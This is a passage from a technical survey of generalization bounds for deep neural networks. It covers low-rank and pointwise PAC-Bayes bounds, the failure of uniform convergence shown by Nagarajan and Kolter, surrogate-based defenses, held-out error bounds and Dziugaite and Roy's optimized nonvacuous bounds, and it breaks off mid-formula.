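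The more ambitious choice is to give $A$ rank $C$ in each layer, where $C$ is the number of classes. At any one input, the network's $C$ scores respond, to first order, to noise in only $C$ directions per layer. This choice replaces $h\ln(dh)$ in Theorem 1 with $C$. For ten classes and 1,024 units per layer, it reduces the smallest possible added term to about 12. The bound is still vacuous for the five-layer network because the Lipschitz product and the stable ranks remain.

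The derivation also has two gaps. First, it approximates the change in output by its first-order term, but the PAC-Bayesian argument requires a limit on the full change. Second, the proof uses one matrix $A$ for all inputs, but the $C$ relevant directions depend on the input. In a single layer with two inputs, for example, noise in the first column of $W$ changes the scores of (1, 0), and noise in the second column changes those of (0, 1). If $A$ captures only the two directions relevant to the first input, it ignores noise that affects the second. Until someone closes this gap, the rank-$C$ bound is better treated as a conjecture.

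Yi and colleagues give similar results for other architectures. For a convolutional layer on images that wrap around at the edges, they count each kernel weight once and compute the spectral norm from the kernel's Fourier transform. That derivation also drops the first-order remainder, and it wrongly treats ReLU as commuting with the Fourier transform. For residual networks, each factor $\|W_i\|_2$ in the Lipschitz product becomes $\|W_i\|_2+1$, so fifty layers of spectral norm 0.1 contribute a factor of 117. The paper contains no numerical experiments for any of these bounds.

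### Low-rank weight matrices

Training often leaves weight matrices with a few large singular values and many small ones. The stable rank records this, but Theorem 1 still multiplies it by the squared Lipschitz product. Ledent and colleagues use a family of measures between the stable rank and the ordinary rank. If $W$ has singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, its Schatten $p$ quasi-norm raised to the power $p$ is $\sum_j\sigma_j^p$. Dividing by the largest singular value to the same power gives

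$$s(p)=\sum_j\Big(\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_1}\Big)^p.$$

At $p=2$ this is the stable rank, and as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the rank.

Weight decay is one reason to expect small values. In a linear network whose $d$ layers multiply to a matrix $A$, the smallest possible sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, which weight decay penalises, is $d\sum_j\sigma_j(A)^{2/d}$. With two layers, a singular value of 0.01 adds 0.02 to this sum and a singular value of 1 adds 2. With 20 layers, they add 12.6 and 20. In a deep network, a small singular value therefore adds almost as much as a large one, so weight decay favours solutions with few nonzero singular values. Similar results exist for networks with activation functions, but only under specific conditions.

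For layers of equal width, reference matrices of zero and the same $p$ in every layer, the added term is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\sqrt{\frac dm\,(d\,r)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}\,(2h)^{\frac{2p+2}{p+2}}\sum_{i=1}^ds_i(p)^{\frac2{p+2}}}+\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{m}},\qquad r=\frac{B\Lambda}{\gamma}.$$

Taking the square root gives $r$ an exponent of $p/(p+2)$, which is 1/2 at $p=2$, 1/3 at $p=1$ and 0 at $p=0$, compared with 1 in Theorem 1. The bound holds simultaneously for all values of $p$ between 0 and 2, so one can choose the best value for each layer after training.

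The proof splits each weight matrix at a threshold $\tau$. Singular values above $\tau$ form a matrix of rank at most $\sum_j\sigma_j^p/\tau^p$, which a modest number of parameters can describe. The rest has a squared Frobenius norm of at most $h\tau^2$, and a norm-based covering argument handles it. Raising $\tau$ reduces the first part's contribution to the bound and increases the second's. Choosing the best $\tau$ gives the exponent $2p/(p+2)$. The earlier compression proof discarded the small singular values, so later layers could magnify the resulting error by the full Lipschitz product.

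Take five 1024×1024 layers, each with one large singular value and 1,023 that are a thousandth of its size, and 60,000 examples. Without constants and logarithms, the first term is:

| $p$ | $s(p)$ | Added term, $r=1$ | Added term, $r=181$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 7 | 40 |
| 2 | 1.001 | 14 | 187 |

Giving the tiny singular values less weight helps when $r$ is small, but for large $r$ it is better to avoid the Lipschitz product by setting $p=0$, although the bound then counts even the weakest directions in full. With $p=0$, the formula would give 2.9 if the layers had exact rank 10 and 0.92 if they had exact rank 1. Low rank brings the formula close to 1, but these figures omit the constants and logarithms.

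Earlier low-rank bounds had other drawbacks. Ledent and colleagues describe one by Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2025) that contains a constant of at least 11 raised to the power $d$, the number of layers. For five layers, this factor is at least 161,051. Another, by Golowich and colleagues, shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt m$ as the number of examples $m$ grows.

This repair doesn't combine well with measuring distance from the starting weights. Ledent and colleagues find that their bounds usually work better with reference matrices set to zero, because the trained matrices are close to low rank but their differences from a random start are not. Smaller layers may not have low rank. The guarantee applies to the original network and uses only norms that one can calculate, but Ledent and colleagues say that it is vacuous for large networks unless one also optimizes the bound aggressively.

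### Low-dimensional features

The signals inside a network can occupy few directions even if its weight matrices have full rank. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, base their bound on these signals. Let $F_{i-1}$ be the matrix whose columns are the inputs to layer $i$ for all training examples. Their result has the informal form

$$\text{generalization gap}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^d(h_i+h_{i-1})\,D_i},$$

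where $h_i$ is the width of layer $i$, $h_0$ the number of inputs, and $D_i$ the effective dimension of $F_{i-1}F_{i-1}^\top$. An effective dimension is a smoothed count of large eigenvalues. One common version counts each eigenvalue $\lambda$ as $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$ for some threshold $\tau$. With $\tau=1$, the eigenvalues 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.01 give an effective dimension of 2.0, although the rank is 4.

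The formula resembles Ledent and colleagues' formula at $p=0$, but uses the effective dimension of a layer's inputs instead of the rank of its weights. It contains no Lipschitz product. With 60,000 examples and five square layers of 1,024 units, its value is below 1 if the effective dimensions average less than about 5.9, but it omits constants and some logarithmic factors.

The proof gives each trained network its own complexity. Fix a prior $\pi$ over networks and consider all networks within distance $\varepsilon$ of the trained one. If this neighbourhood has prior probability $\pi_\varepsilon$, Li and Xu call $\ln(1/\pi_\varepsilon)$ the pointwise dimension. The posterior can be the prior restricted to the neighbourhood, in which case the KL divergence is exactly $\ln(1/\pi_\varepsilon)$. Their basic bound on the gap is a constant times

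$$\inf_{\varepsilon}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi_\varepsilon)}{m}}\right\}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\ln(2m)/\delta)}{m}}.$$

A larger neighbourhood has a higher prior probability, but its members may behave less like the trained network.

To estimate the size of the neighbourhood, Li and Xu use an exact identity instead of the first-order approximation in the proof by Yi and colleagues. For two layers, changing the weights from $W_i$ to $W_i'$ changes the output by

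$$W_2'\big(\phi(W_1'x)-\phi(W_1x)\big)+(W_2'-W_2)\,\phi(W_1x).$$

In the last term, the change in the second layer acts only on $\phi(W_1x)$, the features of the trained network. If these features occupy few directions, most changes to $W_2$ have no effect, so the neighbourhood is large. The prior must be fixed before these directions are known, so the proof spreads it over all possible subspaces. This serves the same purpose as the grid of priors in the proof of Theorem 1, and Li and Xu show that the amount it adds to the bound is of the same order as the rest.

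There is a catch in how the proof measures distance. Two networks count as close only if they behave similarly on new data as well as on the training data. Lemma 1 avoided this issue by requiring closeness on the entire ball of inputs, which brought in the Lipschitz product. Li and Xu instead state two separate theorems for networks:

- Their Theorem 5 holds without further assumptions about the features. Its effective dimension combines the training features with features from the unknown population, so nobody can calculate it from the sample.
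- Their Theorem 6 uses only the observed features. It requires that, at the relevant resolution, the important feature directions in the sample correspond to those in the population. Li and Xu leave it as an open problem to prove this condition from natural properties of the features.

The condition in Theorem 6 must therefore hold for the informal formula above to be a certificate computable from the training set. Li and Xu suggest that setting aside part of the data could also avoid the problem.

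In Li and Xu's experiments, the complexity measure often fell as networks became larger, and training compressed the features. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum also tended to find networks with a lower measure. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective rank near zero. These findings are encouraging, especially because norm-based measures usually grow with width, but the theorems cover fully connected networks, not ResNets. Li and Xu also describe their guarantees as orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones, but a bound that drops from $10^{15}$ to $10^6$ is still vacuous.

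### The repairs side by side

In the table, "computable" means that one can calculate the bound from the trained network, its starting weights and the training data.

| Bound | Factor removed or reduced | Network certified | Computable from the sample? | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur, Li and colleagues | Starting weights in the first layer; $\sqrt h$ no longer multiplies the norms | Original, two layers | Yes | Falls with width but very loose |
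| Lei and Xie | Starting weights; $\sqrt h$ becomes logarithmic | Original, two layers | Yes | Gap bound below 1 on two-class MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Arora and colleagues | Lipschitz product | Compressed copy only | Yes | Far below earlier bounds, still vacuous |
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Lipschitz product | Original | Yes, if no hidden input is too close to zero | Weaker growth with depth |
| Wei and Ma, Jacobian bound | Lipschitz product | Original, smooth activations | Yes | Weaker growth with depth |
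| Wei and Ma, all-layer margin | Lipschitz product | Original | Through Jacobians, for smooth activations | Weaker growth with depth |
| Yi and colleagues, equal sensitivity | Logarithm from the random-matrix inequality, but $h$ becomes $h^2$ | Original | Yes | None |
| Yi and colleagues, rank $C$ | Width, replaced by the number of classes | Original, but the proof has gaps | Yes, if the theorem holds | None |
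| Ledent and colleagues | Power of the Lipschitz product; full rank | Original | Yes | Vacuous for large networks |
| Li and Xu, Theorem 5 | Norm products; unused feature directions | Original | No, it involves the population | Not computable |
| Li and Xu, Theorem 6 | Norm products; unused feature directions | Original | Yes, under an unproved condition | "Orders of magnitude" tighter, which does not imply below 1 |

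## Growth with training data and the limits of uniform convergence

Every bound so far has $\sqrt m$ in the denominator, so it shrinks with more training data if the norms and margins stay the same. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the norms and margins can change enough as $m$ grows to make the bounds larger.

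### Bounds that rise while the error falls

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on varying numbers $m$ of MNIST images. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and stopped each run when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Setting $\gamma=10$ in the bounds therefore kept the margin loss at most about 0.01 for every $m$.

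The test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, so using 16 times as many images cut it to about 30% of its original value. Over the same range, the Lipschitz product grew about in proportion to $m$. The bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, so 16 times the data made them at least 6.6 times larger.

The separate measurements roughly account for this exponent. With the weights measured from their initial values $Z_i$, and with $B$, $\gamma$, depth and width fixed, the added term in Theorem 1 is proportional to

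$$\frac{\Lambda}{\sqrt m}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|W_i-Z_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}}.$$

The first factor grows as $m/\sqrt m=m^{0.5}$. The distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. If the five layers share the growth of the Lipschitz product equally, each spectral norm grows as $m^{0.2}$, and the second factor grows as $m^{0.4}/m^{0.2}=m^{0.2}$. The product of the two factors then grows as $m^{0.7}$.

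A larger $\gamma$ does not solve the problem. When Nagarajan and Kolter set $\gamma$ to the median training margin, which already puts the margin loss at 0.5, the bounds still grew as $m^{0.48}$, because the median margin grew only as $m^{0.2}$. Other settings gave different rates:

| Setting | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, batch size 1 | $m^{-0.43}$ | $m^{0.68}$ |
| Width 128, batch size 1 | not stated | $m^{0.94}$ |
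| Width 2,000, batch size 1 | not stated | $m^{0.79}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $m^{-0.35}$ | $m^{-0.066}$ at best |
| Batch size 32 | $m^{-0.44}$ | $m^{-0.23}$ |

With batches of 32, the bounds did fall as the training set grew, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, larger batches lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude while the test error rose slightly. Jiang and colleagues had also found that ranking batch sizes by the spectral bound gives the wrong order.

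Noise in the updates is a plausible cause of this growth. Two networks that started from the same weights but trained on different samples ended up further apart as $m$ grew, as did two networks trained on the same sample in a different order. Every network on the straight line between two such solutions had about the same test error. Noisy updates therefore seem to move the weights a long way in directions that hardly affect test error, and all of this movement counts toward the norms.

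This growth does not always occur. Dziugaite and colleagues found that most of their 24 measures correctly predicted the effect of changing the training set size. However, the earlier estimates of how many examples would bring a bound below 1 held the norms fixed, and in the batch-size-1 experiments, more training data moved the bounds further above 1.

### A linear classifier that memorizes noise

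Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was the problem, and they built a linear example in which it provably fails. Each input has two parts, $x=(x_1,x_2)$. The signal $x_1$ has $K$ coordinates, with $K$ small, and equals $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The noise $x_2$ has $D$ coordinates, with $D$ much larger than $m$. These coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $32/D$, and they don't depend on the label.

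The classifier predicts the sign of $\langle w_1,x_1\rangle+\langle w_2,x_2\rangle$. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step with learning rate 1 to increase the margin on every example. The result is

$$w_1=2m\,u,\qquad w_2=\sum_{j=1}^m y_j\,x_{2,j},$$

where $x_{2,j}$ is the noise in training example $j$. So $w_1$ points in the right direction, and $w_2$ is a sum of memorized noise vectors.

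On any example, the signal contributes $4m\|u\|^2=4$ to the margin. The contribution of $w_2$ depends on whether the classifier has met that noise before. On a training example, $w_2$ contains the example's own noise vector, which adds its squared length, about 32. The other $m-1$ noise vectors add a random term with standard deviation $32\sqrt{m/D}$, or about 1 if $D=1000m$. For that choice of $D$:

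| Example | Signal | Own noise | Other noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | ±1 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | none | ±1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | ±1 | about −28 |

The classifier gets every training example right and misclassifies about 4 new examples in 100,000. But if we replace every $x_2$ in the training set $S$ with $-x_2$, leaving the signals and labels unchanged, the classifier gets every example in the resulting set $S'$ wrong.

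The example also reproduces the growth of the norms. The squared length of $w$ is about $36m$, and inputs have length about $\sqrt{32}$, so the ratio $B^2\|w\|^2/\gamma^2$ in the margin bound for linear classifiers is about $32\times36m/36^2\approx0.89m$. Dividing by $m$ and taking the square root gives about 0.94 for any training set size.

### Why the bad samples cannot be discarded

A looser choice of norm is not to blame for this failure. Nagarajan and Kolter consider the smallest class that uniform convergence could use, which contains only the classifiers that the algorithm actually outputs. A bound may fail with probability $\delta$, so one first chooses a collection $\mathcal S_\delta$ of training sets with total probability at least $1-\delta$ and ignores all others. Let $h_S$ be the classifier trained on $S$. The tightest possible two-sided bound is the largest value of

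$$\big|\,\text{test error of }h_S-\text{error of }h_S\text{ on }T\,\big|$$

over all pairs of training sets $S$ and $T$ in $\mathcal S_\delta$. The classifier and the sample vary separately because the guarantee has to hold for every classifier in the class on every sample that remains.

For any one classifier $h_S$, the set $S'$ is a negligible exception, because a random sample will almost never be this negated copy of $S$. But each classifier has a different exception, and the same discarded fraction $\delta$ of samples must include them all.

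Negating the noise does not change its distribution, so $S'$ is as likely a training set as $S$. Negating it again gives back $S$, so the training sets come in pairs. A collection that never contains both members of a pair has probability at most 1/2, so discarding at least one member of every pair would require $\delta\ge1/2$.

The formal proof lists four events for a random training set:

- $S$ belongs to $\mathcal S_\delta$.
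- $S'$ belongs to $\mathcal S_\delta$.
- $h_S$ has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$.
- $h_S$ misclassifies all of $S'$.

Each event fails with probability at most $\delta$, so for $\delta<1/4$ some training set satisfies all four. Taking $T=S'$ then shows that the tightest bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The same theorem shows that the true generalization gap is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $D$ exceeds $m$ by a large enough factor, which grows with $\ln(m/\delta)$ and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Two-sided uniform convergence can give a nearly vacuous guarantee even when every classifier in the class has a test error below $\varepsilon$.

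### Two spheres and a wide ReLU network

The linear example has coordinates that contain only noise. To show a similar failure in a network, Nagarajan and Kolter used points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres with radii 1 and 1.1. A point's class depends only on which sphere it lies on. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on training sets of 4,000 to 65,000 points, using batches of 64 and the same stopping rule as on MNIST.

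Test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point straight outward or inward onto the other sphere and flipped its label. The network misclassified them all, even when there were about 60,000. Because the points are spread evenly over both spheres, the moved set has the same distribution as the training set, and the earlier argument applies. Plots showed that the decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to enclose the nearest part of the other sphere. Around random new points, the boundary mostly stayed between the spheres.

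Gilmer and colleagues had already used such spheres to study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that their result was not enough to show that uniform convergence fails. They found errors close to random test points, but this argument depends on a whole set of misclassified points that corresponds to the training examples.

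The sphere result is experimental because nobody has a formula for the trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that uniform convergence fails for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and a fixed hidden layer. They conjecture that ordinary deep networks behave similarly, with a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities that depend on the training set.

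### Individual bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds

In the linear example, the argument about the worst classifier in a class also applies to Theorem 1, even though the theorem gives each network its own value. A two-sided guarantee for the single classifier $h_S$ must hold on every sample in $\mathcal S_\delta$. For most training sets, $\mathcal S_\delta$ includes $S'$, where the gap is at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the guarantee must be at least that large for most of the classifiers that training produces.

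PAC-Bayes bounds look one-sided, since they limit only how far the test error exceeds the training error. Their complexity term nevertheless controls differences in both directions. Let $a$ be the average training error of the noisy classifiers and $b$ their average test error. A sharper form of the PAC-Bayes theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that

$$a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{m-1}.$$

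The left side is large whenever $a$ and $b$ are far apart, whichever is bigger. In Theorem 1, the posterior $Q$ depends only on the trained weights, so we can evaluate the inequality on $S'$ instead of $S$. The noise in Lemma 1 is too small to correct the errors on $S'$ at margin $\gamma/2$, so $a=1$ there and the left side equals $\ln(1/b)$. If $b=0.01$, the KL divergence must be at least about 4.6 nats per training example. Even the sharper PAC-Bayes theorem from the proof section then adds about 1.5 to the training error.

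Nagarajan and Kolter prove a related result for the two main ways of turning PAC-Bayes bounds into guarantees for a single network. The first is the method of Neyshabur and colleagues, for which the added term in the linear example is at least about $1-3.5\varepsilon$. The second includes Nagarajan and Kolter's own noise-resilience bound.

### How far the examples generalize

Neither construction uses real images, and small changes can remove the effect. Nagarajan and Kolter report that with an outer radius of 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified both the test points and the moved points perfectly. They suggest informally that smaller irregularities may remain and would still be a problem for a bound that has to cover many data distributions. They also note that uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

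Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the sphere result to the architecture. They analysed infinitely wide ReLU networks that have a bias only at the output and train with squared error. Such a network's output changes linearly along any ray from the origin. If $x$ has length $r$ and $\tilde x$ is the same point moved to length $\tilde r$, then

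$$f(\tilde x)=\frac{\tilde r}{r}f(x)+c\Big(1-\frac{\tilde r}{r}\Big),$$

where $c$ depends on the training set and the size of the output bias. Suppose the inner sphere has label 1 and the outer sphere has label −1. After training, $f(x)=1$ on an inner training point. Moving that point from radius 1 to 1.1 gives $1.1-0.1c$, which has the correct negative sign only if $c$ exceeds 11. Without a bias, $c=0$ and the network always gets the moved point wrong. With an outer radius of 2, the new output is $2-c$, so $c$ only needs to exceed 2, which may explain why the effect disappeared.

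Bachmann and colleagues show, in theory and in experiments, that a sufficiently large output bias removes the failure, and they find critical sample sizes beyond which it vanishes. They attribute the failure to this data set and to a network that relies more on an input's direction than on its length, and they question whether it matters for realistic data. Their results weaken the sphere experiment as evidence about image classifiers, but they don't affect the linear proof or explain why the norm-based bounds grew on MNIST.

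### One-sided guarantees

A more basic objection concerns the direction of the failure. In the linear example, uniform convergence fails because the classifier does well on new data but badly on $S'$. To guarantee low test error, we need to rule out the opposite case, a classifier that does well on its training set but badly on new data. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, conclude that the example only rules out using uniform convergence to prove that a predictor is poor.

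Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, work through this distinction for linear regression. Their labels depend on a few signal coordinates plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the inputs contain a huge number of weak, irrelevant coordinates. They study the shortest weight vector that fits the training labels exactly. Its expected squared error approaches $\sigma^2$, the best possible value, as the sample grows.

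Two-sided uniform convergence cannot show this. In the extreme case with no signal, the labels $y$ are pure noise. A predictor trained on the same data with all irrelevant coordinates negated outputs $-y$ on the original inputs. Its squared error on those inputs is $(2y)^2$, which averages $4\sigma^2$, while its error on new data is about $\sigma^2$. Any two-sided bound must therefore be at least $3\sigma^2$, even if it covers only the algorithm's typical outputs.

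A one-sided bound exists in such examples, but only in a circular sense. If we already know that nearly every output of the algorithm has low test error, then the test error of those outputs cannot exceed their training error by much. It is hard to prove a one-sided bound without knowing this first. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing techniques bound the absolute difference between test and training error, and they see no easy way to make these techniques one-sided.

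Zhou and colleagues find a less circular alternative by considering only predictors with zero training error. This excludes the troublesome pair, because its predictor has nonzero error on its sample. For their regression problem, they prove a tight uniform bound over all predictors that fit the data exactly and have norm below a given limit. In this problem, low norm and an exact fit together guarantee good predictions, though neither is enough alone. So a form of uniform convergence can explain why this predictor works. The result is for a particular linear model with Gaussian data, and nobody has turned it into a bound for deep ReLU networks.

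Margin bounds can also be large when the classifier with the largest margin generalizes well. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) studies a linear problem in which classifiers with nearly the largest possible margin generalize well, but those with a smaller, still large margin may not. Suppose a classifier with half the largest margin has an error of 0.4. A bound of the form $G/\gamma$ must be at least 0.4 for this classifier. If $G$ is the same for both classifiers, doubling the margin halves the bound, so it is at least 0.2 for the largest-margin classifier, however accurate that classifier is. The paper proves that if bounds of the form $G/\gamma^p$ must also hold for a transformed version of the data distribution, they stay above a constant with probability just under 1/2, even at the largest margin. For fixed norms, the complexity term in Theorem 1 has this form with $p=1$.

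### Bounding a surrogate instead

Setting $w_2$ to zero in the linear example leaves a simple classifier with few weights and a small, valid bound. The two classifiers agree on almost all new data. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, build a general method on this idea. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate $Q$, a predictor or a random mixture of predictors that behaves like the learned one. For the learned predictor $h$, the expected generalization gap is the sum of three expected differences:

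1. the test error of $h$ minus the test error of $Q$;
2. the test error of $Q$ minus the training error of $Q$;
3. the training error of $Q$ minus the training error of $h$.

Uniform convergence only has to control the second difference, and other methods handle the first and third.

One of their examples uses strings of binary digits. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings made by flipping every digit of a training input. With strings of 100 digits and 60,000 examples, its test error is below $10^{-25}$, but two-sided uniform convergence gives a bound of nearly 1, for the same reason as before.

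The surrogate drops the first $k$ digits of each training input and averages over all the ways to fill them in. The remaining digits don't determine exactly where the opposites lie, so the surrogate's error on the set of opposites falls to about $2^{-k}$. Its average test error is the same as the original's. The resulting bound is small only if $k$ is large enough. The formula of Negrea and colleagues bounds the original classifier's expected gap by 0.85 with $k=20$ and by about 0.0008 with $k=30$.

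A similar argument for linear regression uses as its surrogate the shortest weight vector that fits the same inputs with noise-free labels. Here the third difference tends to the noise variance as the sample grows, not to zero, so uniform convergence explains only part of the result.

This is a good answer to the claim that uniform convergence has no place in an explanation, but it is less helpful for calculating a guarantee. Building the surrogates requires knowing how the digits are distributed or what the labels would be without noise, and we know neither for a trained image classifier. The neighbouring networks in Li and Xu's 2026 pointwise bound play a role somewhat similar to that of the surrogates.

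### What the predictor alone can reveal

Bartlett and Long followed their objection with a negative result about guarantees of good performance. It covers any bound whose value depends only on the learned predictor, the number of examples and $\delta$, even if its proof does not use uniform convergence. They again consider the shortest weight vector that fits noisy regression data exactly, and compare two situations:

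- In the first, only a limited number of inputs can ever occur, a constant multiple of $m$. The training set therefore contains a substantial share of them. Where it contains an input once, the predictor has memorized one noisy label. A fresh label for that input has independent noise, so the expected squared error there is twice the noise variance, when the best predictor would achieve the noise variance itself. The predictor's average excess error stays above a constant.
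- In the second, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so a new input never coincides with a training input. The memorized noise then hardly matters, and the excess error is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt m$.

Bartlett and Long choose the label noise in the second case so that the learned predictors have the same distribution in both. They can do this because the algorithm depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each one. A bound computed from the predictor alone therefore also has the same distribution in both cases. It must be large to be valid in the first, so it is also large in the second, where the predictor is nearly optimal. For most sample sizes, this happens with probability at least 1/2. The theorem assumes only that the bound does not get much worse when the sample grows slightly.

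This result does not apply directly to Theorem 1, because the theorem also uses the training margins. A bound that uses the full training set could, for instance, account for repeated inputs. The result also depends on noisy labels.

### Bounds that are tight for every algorithm

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) consider bounds that can also use the training set. They show that for a class with VC dimension $v$ and at most $v/2$ training examples, no such bound can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

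The argument starts with $v$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the true labels are chosen at random, one algorithm always returns the true labelling, and another picks at random among all the labellings that fit the training set. The training set and returned classifier have the same joint distribution in both cases, so a bound that uses only these two things cannot distinguish the algorithms. The first algorithm has zero test error. The second labels unseen inputs at random, and these make up at least half of the total, so its error is about 1/4 or more. Because the two errors differ by at least about 1/4, any estimate of the test error from the training set and classifier is off by about 1/8 or more, at least around half the time, for one of the two algorithms.

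The first algorithm is unrealistic because it needs the answer in advance, and a bound that accounts for the training method could distinguish it from the second. Gastpar and colleagues show that this approach has limits. If an algorithm learns one part of a sufficiently rich class well, no estimate of its error can be accurate for all distributions, even if the estimate uses a complete description of the algorithm.

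One example uses functions that multiply each input coordinate by a coefficient, add the results and take the remainder after division by 11, which gives 11 classes. Any two different functions of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a learner with too few examples to identify the function has a test error of either 0 or about 0.91. For learners that favour a particular subset of these functions, every estimate of the test error is off by about 0.45 or more with probability above 0.4 for some distributions, compared with a probability of 0.5 of being wrong when guessing at random between the two possible values.

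Gastpar and colleagues count spectral-norm bounds among those that cannot be uniformly tight, but acknowledge that others may disagree. They recommend that every new bound state the distributions or training methods for which it should be tight. Their result does not rule out a small bound for a particular network on a particular data set. A bound may be very loose for random labellings and still be useful for photographs of animals. The theorem therefore helps explain why Jiang and colleagues found no measure that worked everywhere, but not why the value for an MNIST classifier is in the millions.

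### Is there still a mystery?

Most of the problems described above do not undermine Wilson's 2025 argument that generalization is less mysterious than many researchers claim. He favours prior-weighted bounds, which include a penalty of $\ln(1/P(f))$ and can be small for a very large network if training finds a function $f$ with a high prior probability $P(f)$.

Wilson's kind of bound also holds in both directions with nearly the same penalty, so in the linear example it has to cover the classifier's failure on $S'$. That requires $\ln(1/P(f))$ to be at least about $2m$, or two nats per training example. No choice of prior avoids this, because the learned weights contain a record of the training noise. The bound is therefore as vacuous as the others for this classifier, although a bound for the simplified classifier with $w_2=0$ would be small.

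Whether his argument works for real networks therefore depends on how much training data they store in this way. The MNIST experiments suggest that the weights absorb much noise from training, at least with small batches. They do not show how much of this noise a simpler description of the network could leave out. Compression-based certificates try to exploit such simpler descriptions.

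## Getting a guarantee below 1 by other methods

An error bound below 1 is usually available for a trained classifier, but rarely from its weight norms. The simplest method uses labelled examples that were not used in training. The others use only the training data, and their bounds apply to a modified network instead of the one that ordinary training produces.

### Held-out data

Suppose 10,000 labelled examples stay unused until training is over. The network does not depend on them, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound. With $\delta=0.05$, it adds

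$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times10{,}000}}=\sqrt{\frac{2.996}{20{,}000}}\approx0.0122$$

to the measured error, or about 1.2 percentage points. If the network misclassifies 1.5% of the held-out examples, its test error is at most 2.7% with 95% confidence. Its width, depth and norms don't matter.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for an error rate near 50%, where chance variation is largest, so a sharper calculation helps when errors are rare. This calculation uses $\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$, the left side of the sharper PAC-Bayes theorem in the previous section. If $a$ is the error on $n$ held-out examples, the largest $b\ge a$ with $\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)\le\ln(1/\delta)/n$ is a valid upper limit on the test error. For the same network, this limit is 1.8%.

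Reusing the test set breaks the guarantee. If 1,000 classifiers guess at random between two classes, nearly all of them will score within about a percentage point of 50% on 10,000 test examples. Reversing the answers of those that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 1,000 gives about 60% accuracy on the test set, but still only 50% on new data.

The final classifier depends on the test set through 1,000 yes-or-no results, so it could be any of $2^{1000}$ classifiers. A union bound over all of them adds 19 percentage points instead of 1.2, which is enough to cover the ten-point gap. For 1,000 networks that were all fixed before the first test, the union bound adds only 2.2 points in total. The usual precaution is to choose between networks on a separate validation set and use the test set once.

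### Fitting the noise to the network

PAC-Bayes bounds can also give useful values without any held-out data. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were the first to show this for networks with many more weights than training examples. They used 55,000 MNIST images and the two-class problem of separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Their procedure has four steps:

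1. Train a network in the usual way from random initial weights.
2. Centre a Gaussian prior at those initial weights, with a variance $\lambda$ from a list fixed in advance.
3. Give every weight its own noise variance. Then use gradient descent to adjust the weights, their variances and $\lambda$ so that the PAC-Bayes bound becomes as small as possible.
4. Estimate the noisy network's training error from 150,000 random draws of the weights, and solve the kl inequality for the largest possible test error.

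The results hold with 96.5% confidence:

| Hidden layers | Labels | Weights | KL divergence | Test error of noisy network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | True | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | True | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units | Random | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | Vacuous |

Theorem 1 comes from the same PAC-Bayes framework, but for a network with one hidden layer and these inputs, the KL divergence in its proof is at least about 12 million. Fitting the noise reduces it to 5,144 for several reasons. If a weight moves by $\Delta$ from its initial value and ends with noise variance $s$, it adds

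$$\frac12\Big(\frac{\Delta^2}{\lambda}+\frac s\lambda-1-\ln\frac s\lambda\Big)$$

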